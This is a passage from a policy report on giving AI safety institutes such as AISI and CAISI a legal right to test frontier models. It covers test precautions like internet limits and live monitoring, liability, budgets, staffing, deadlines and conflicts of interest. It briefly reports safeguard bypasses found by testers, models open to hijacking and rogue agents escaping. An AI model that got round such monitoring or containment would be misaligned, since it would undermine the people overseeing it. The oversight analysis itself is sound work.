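- keep agents off the internet unless a named official approves access and records the reason
- monitor each test as it runs, with a system that can stop it
- tell agents what they may not do, and check that they can solve the task within those limits
- use internet addresses reserved for testing, so that an invented company cannot turn out to be real
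- warn the developer and anyone affected within 24 hours of discovering an incident
- let outside investigators examine serious incidents

AISI has already adopted some of these measures voluntarily. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute, with help from the NCSC, has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. A statute would make it harder for a future director to drop these precautions when a test was urgent.

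Monitoring adds to the cost of testing. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. At that rate, an institute spending £1 million on computing for its tests would need another £200,000 to monitor them. Keeping agents off the internet may also make a test less realistic. But AISI later studied GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software projects entirely in simulation, so at least some of this work does not require the live internet.

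The law also needs to settle who pays when a test goes wrong. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and 1,000 companies had then spent £10,000 each on repairs. British companies could sue the government for negligence, but courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses. An American company might be unable to sue AISI in US courts, where foreign government bodies generally have immunity. 4chan faced this obstacle when it sued Ofcom.

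Many British regulators cannot be sued for damages unless they act in bad faith. This protection makes sense for an institute's findings, since a developer might otherwise sue whenever an honest report hurt its share price, but it makes less sense when a test harms people who never agreed to take part. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith only if they also follow established best practice, and want to avoid a gap in liability.

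If a public institute's inspection causes harm, the government could compensate victims without requiring them to prove negligence. Space law already requires a country that launches a satellite to pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million.

If the law forces a developer to supply a model with its filters off, the developer should not pay for the institute's mistakes. But it should share the cost if it hid information about the model that would have made the institute more careful.

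If thieves stole a model's weights from an institute, the developer could lose billions of pounds. The Treasury could promise compensation, but it could not get the weights back or stop the thieves from using them. The law should therefore make testing on the developer's computers the default. An institute should get its own copy only if it can show that it needs one to answer a serious safety question and can protect it as well as the developer does.

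## Whether institutes could test in time and act on what they find

An institute that tests on a developer's computers does not have to pay to protect a copy of the weights, but it still needs people to design the tests and interpret the results. Most institutes have few such people, and new models appear faster than the institutes can test them thoroughly.

### Money, staff and computing

Published figures for CAISI's funding differ because some include a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also got a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, spreads the loan over 2025 and 2026, which gives a total of about $15 million for 2026.

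The loan also explains why comparisons with Britain vary. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million. That is almost nine times CAISI's $10 million, close to the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI has one-eighth of AISI's budget. If CAISI's budget includes the loan, AISI's is almost six times as large, which is the ratio in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

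| Body | Money | People and computing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About £66 million a year before the 2026 Budget | Roughly 100 staff, with priority access to British research supercomputers |
| CAISI | $10 million for 2026, or about $15 million with the loan | Probably about 30 staff, since AISI has more than three times as many |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million over three years for outside technical help, on top of its own running costs | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not testers; it can make developers supply computing |
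| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | Researchers at the National Research Council and in a grant programme |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million in 2022 for the university centre that hosts it, which also does other work | University researchers |

The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan.

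Most of that money would pay for people. IFP's estimate includes less than $6 million for computing, because running a model costs far less than training one. An institute usually tests a closed model on the developer's machines, so it needs its own chips mainly for its research and for models with published weights.

Analysing the results can cost more than running the test. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000, at $168 each. METR used $400,000 worth of model queries to analyse the Hugging Face attack, more than the $350,000 IFP allows for employing one technical specialist for a year.

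### What the British Budget pays for

Britain's October 2026 Budget put another £500 million into AI testing and security. 10 Downing Street says the money covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI gets only £120 million of it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not specify over how many years. If the £120 million is spread over three years, AISI's annual budget will rise by about 60%.

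Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists three other large sums:

- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a new laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats
- £154 million for cyber defences
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents

With AISI's share, these total £479 million, so they may account for most of the £500 million. This is uncertain because Downing Street's description does not mention biosecurity.

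### How long a test takes

Testers have had less time as releases have become more frequent. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but gave some testers less than a week with its o3 model. METR had about three weeks with o3 and about four with GPT-5 later that year.

The dates for 2026 are less precise, but they suggest that institutes often test models right up to launch or after it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the company took the model offline in June, according to Transformer. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, and AISI was still testing it on 12 October. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so a four-week test of one would have overlapped with a test of the other.

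A short test can still find a serious fault. AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Justifying confidence that a model has no such fault takes much longer, because testers have to try many methods and check that any failure to find a fault reflects the model and not a badly designed test. An institute that gets a model a week before release can therefore report serious faults it finds, but it can give little assurance that there are no others.

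### How many models an institute could test

The following estimate shows how many people an institute would need to test every major release. Its assumptions are illustrative:

- Five developers each release six versions a year that need a full test, which makes 30 tests.
- Each test takes six weeks: one to prepare, four to test and one to write up the results.
- Each test occupies ten people full-time.
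- Each person works 44 weeks a year.

The tests would take 30 × 6 × 10 = 1,800 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 41 people. At IFP's cost per specialist, that would come to just over $14 million, nearly all of CAISI's funding for 2026.

Suppose half of each institute's staff can work on these tests, while the rest do research, build new tests or run the organisation.

| Institute | Testers | Full tests a year with ten people each | With twenty people each |
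|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 50 | 36 | 18 |
| CAISI | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| A small institute | 10 | 7 | 3 |

On these assumptions, AISI could just about test every major release, but CAISI could test only about a third. Both institutes have completed more evaluations than the capacity in CAISI's row would seem to allow, so many of those were probably smaller than the ones assumed here. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, and 30 full tests a year would roughly double that pace.

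The estimate leaves out the extra work that continuing access would create. Assigning two people to each of the five developers would take up another ten staff, and AISI would no longer have enough. Institutes also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models. A model beat AISI's Zero Energy test far sooner than AISI had expected, whereas IFP expects a set of tests to last many years without major updates.

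Private evaluators could add some capacity, but shortening some tests would be cheaper. An institute could spend a week on every new version and keep the full six weeks for those that score much higher than their predecessors or have weaker safeguards.

### When a missed deadline clears a model

Models do not arrive at regular intervals, so an institute with enough staff for its average workload can still fall behind. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models, but would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware.

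If three developers submitted models on 1 March 2027 and CAISI had six weeks to test them, its 15 testers could complete one full test and staff half of another. On 12 April, the other two models could go on sale without a completed test, even though every developer had obeyed the law.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. OpenAI's proposal includes some safeguards, since the duty would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. A company reasonably should not have to wait indefinitely because Congress has underfunded an agency, but an extension of, say, two weeks would address that concern with much less risk than automatic permission.

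Drug regulation offers evidence that deadlines can lower the quality of reviews. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies fees to pay for more reviewers and, in return, committed to target dates for its decisions. Reviews became much faster. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times more likely than drugs approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis, and companies withdrew few drugs in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

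The drug deadlines are also milder than the one OpenAI proposes, because a company still cannot sell its drug if the FDA is late. Under OpenAI's proposal, an overworked AI institute would face the same temptation to hurry, and the model would be cleared if the institute did not finish in time.

### What happens after a finding

Institutes most often report a fault privately to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. After CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

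Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI's larger staff makes a difference, though CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities privately.

An institute can also publish its findings. AISI released its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. CAISI used to publish assessments too, including one in September 2025 that found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

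Britain has no regulator that could stop a release, although referring the case to one would be the obvious next step if a developer refused to fix a serious fault. The National Agentic Security Unit might take over some cases after an agent has escaped, but it would be less useful for a dangerous model that has not yet caused an incident.

Releases that a government delayed because of an institute's findings are harder to find. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and in the delay to GPT-5.6. CAISI had apparently tested Fable, and its head had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. The outcome depended more on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

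A government with good test results and the power to stop a model can therefore still base its decision on other reasons. A law could make the results harder to ignore. In England and Wales, an organisation that receives a coroner's report about preventing future deaths must reply within 56 days and say what it will do. An access law could similarly require ministers to answer a serious warning from AISI, but within days, and to tell Parliament why if they decide not to act.

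Evidence from workplace safety suggests that inspection works when someone can act on the result. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries, which California had chosen at random for inspection, with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. They reported in 2012 that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors could fine employers and order repairs, which AISI and CAISI cannot do. The comparison also relied on injuries being common enough to count, so the same method could not show whether inspections had prevented a rare AI catastrophe.

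### Whether institutes would repeat each other's work

If every country passed an access law, a developer might have to help ten institutes run similar tests on the same model. Suppose each institute needed two of the company's engineers for six weeks. All ten would then need 120 engineer-weeks per model, and six models a year would occupy about 16 engineers full-time. OpenAI or Google could easily spare that many, but a small developer might struggle to.

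Having many deadlines and many people with access would probably cause more trouble than the demands on engineers' time. A company would have to wait for the slowest of ten institutes, and each additional group of examiners would give thieves another target.

Institutes can reduce the burden by dividing the work. In 2024, the British and American institutes each ran their own tests on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published a joint report. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes also use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so they can reuse each other's tests.

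The international network has tried working together in three exercises:

- In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Small differences in their methods affected the scores.
- In early 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, and each institute checked the languages its staff knew. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI systems that graded the answers made mistakes that people had to correct.
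- In July 2025, members tested whether agents leaked private information, helped with fraud or carried out cyberattacks. The results depended partly on settings such as how much text an agent could produce before the test ended.

The second exercise is good evidence that sharing the work can improve it, because a British tester could not easily have judged an answer in Korean or Swahili. The exercises also show that two institutes may disagree about the same model just because they used different settings, so a government should not rely on a foreign result without knowing how the tests were run. All three exercises used models that were already public, and they did not test whether members would trust each other with an unreleased model or with findings that could help an attacker.

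One institute could lead the testing of unreleased models for each risk. AISI might test for cyberattack skills and CAISI for chemical weapons risks, while a second institute repeats a small part of each test. Some repetition is worthwhile because one institute may miss a fault that another finds. OpenAI wants audits that several countries will accept. Khan agrees that common standards would save effort but warns that they would let the industry concentrate its lobbying on a single set of rules.

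### Dependence on the companies under test

Institutes need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. Khan considers such moves almost unavoidable. An examiner who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody asks for a favour.

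Past employment at a developer can also lead the government to distrust an official. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

Rules can limit the conflict of interest. An institute could bar staff from testing a former employer's models for a year and adopt the cooling-off periods proposed for private evaluators. A long cooling-off period would probably discourage recruits unless the government paid them during it. IFP's estimate uses a top ordinary federal salary of $195,200, already well below what developers pay.

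OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. That is more than the extra money for AISI in the Budget. Developers do not fund AISI's budget, but a minister deciding whether to fine one of these companies for refusing access would know that the laboratory depended on its help.

Shared research makes institutes dependent on developers in a subtler way. OpenAI proposed that CAISI work with developers on ways to measure how far AI can improve itself, partly using data the developers supply. Some cooperation is necessary because the companies know the most about their own systems. But if they influence what counts as a dangerous score, a legal right to run the test is less useful. Khan would have the institute publish its methods, get outside experts to check them, and keep the final decision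 about them.

A statutory right of access would help most by reducing the fear of losing access. AISI has published embarrassing findings without a clear case of retaliation, but under a voluntary agreement its staff have to consider whether the next report might lead a developer to withdraw access. If the developer could not lawfully do that, staff would have less reason to soften their conclusions, though they would still depend on the developer for informal help.

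A statutory right of access would not make an institute independent of its own government. CAISI's recent difficulties have come mainly from the White House, which was reportedly planning in October to bring in three senior CAISI officials (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). An access law could give the institute's director a fixed term and let the institute publish its findings after a set period, with only dangerous details or trade secrets removed. Ministers who wanted to suppress an unwelcome result would then have to change the law or defend their decision in public.
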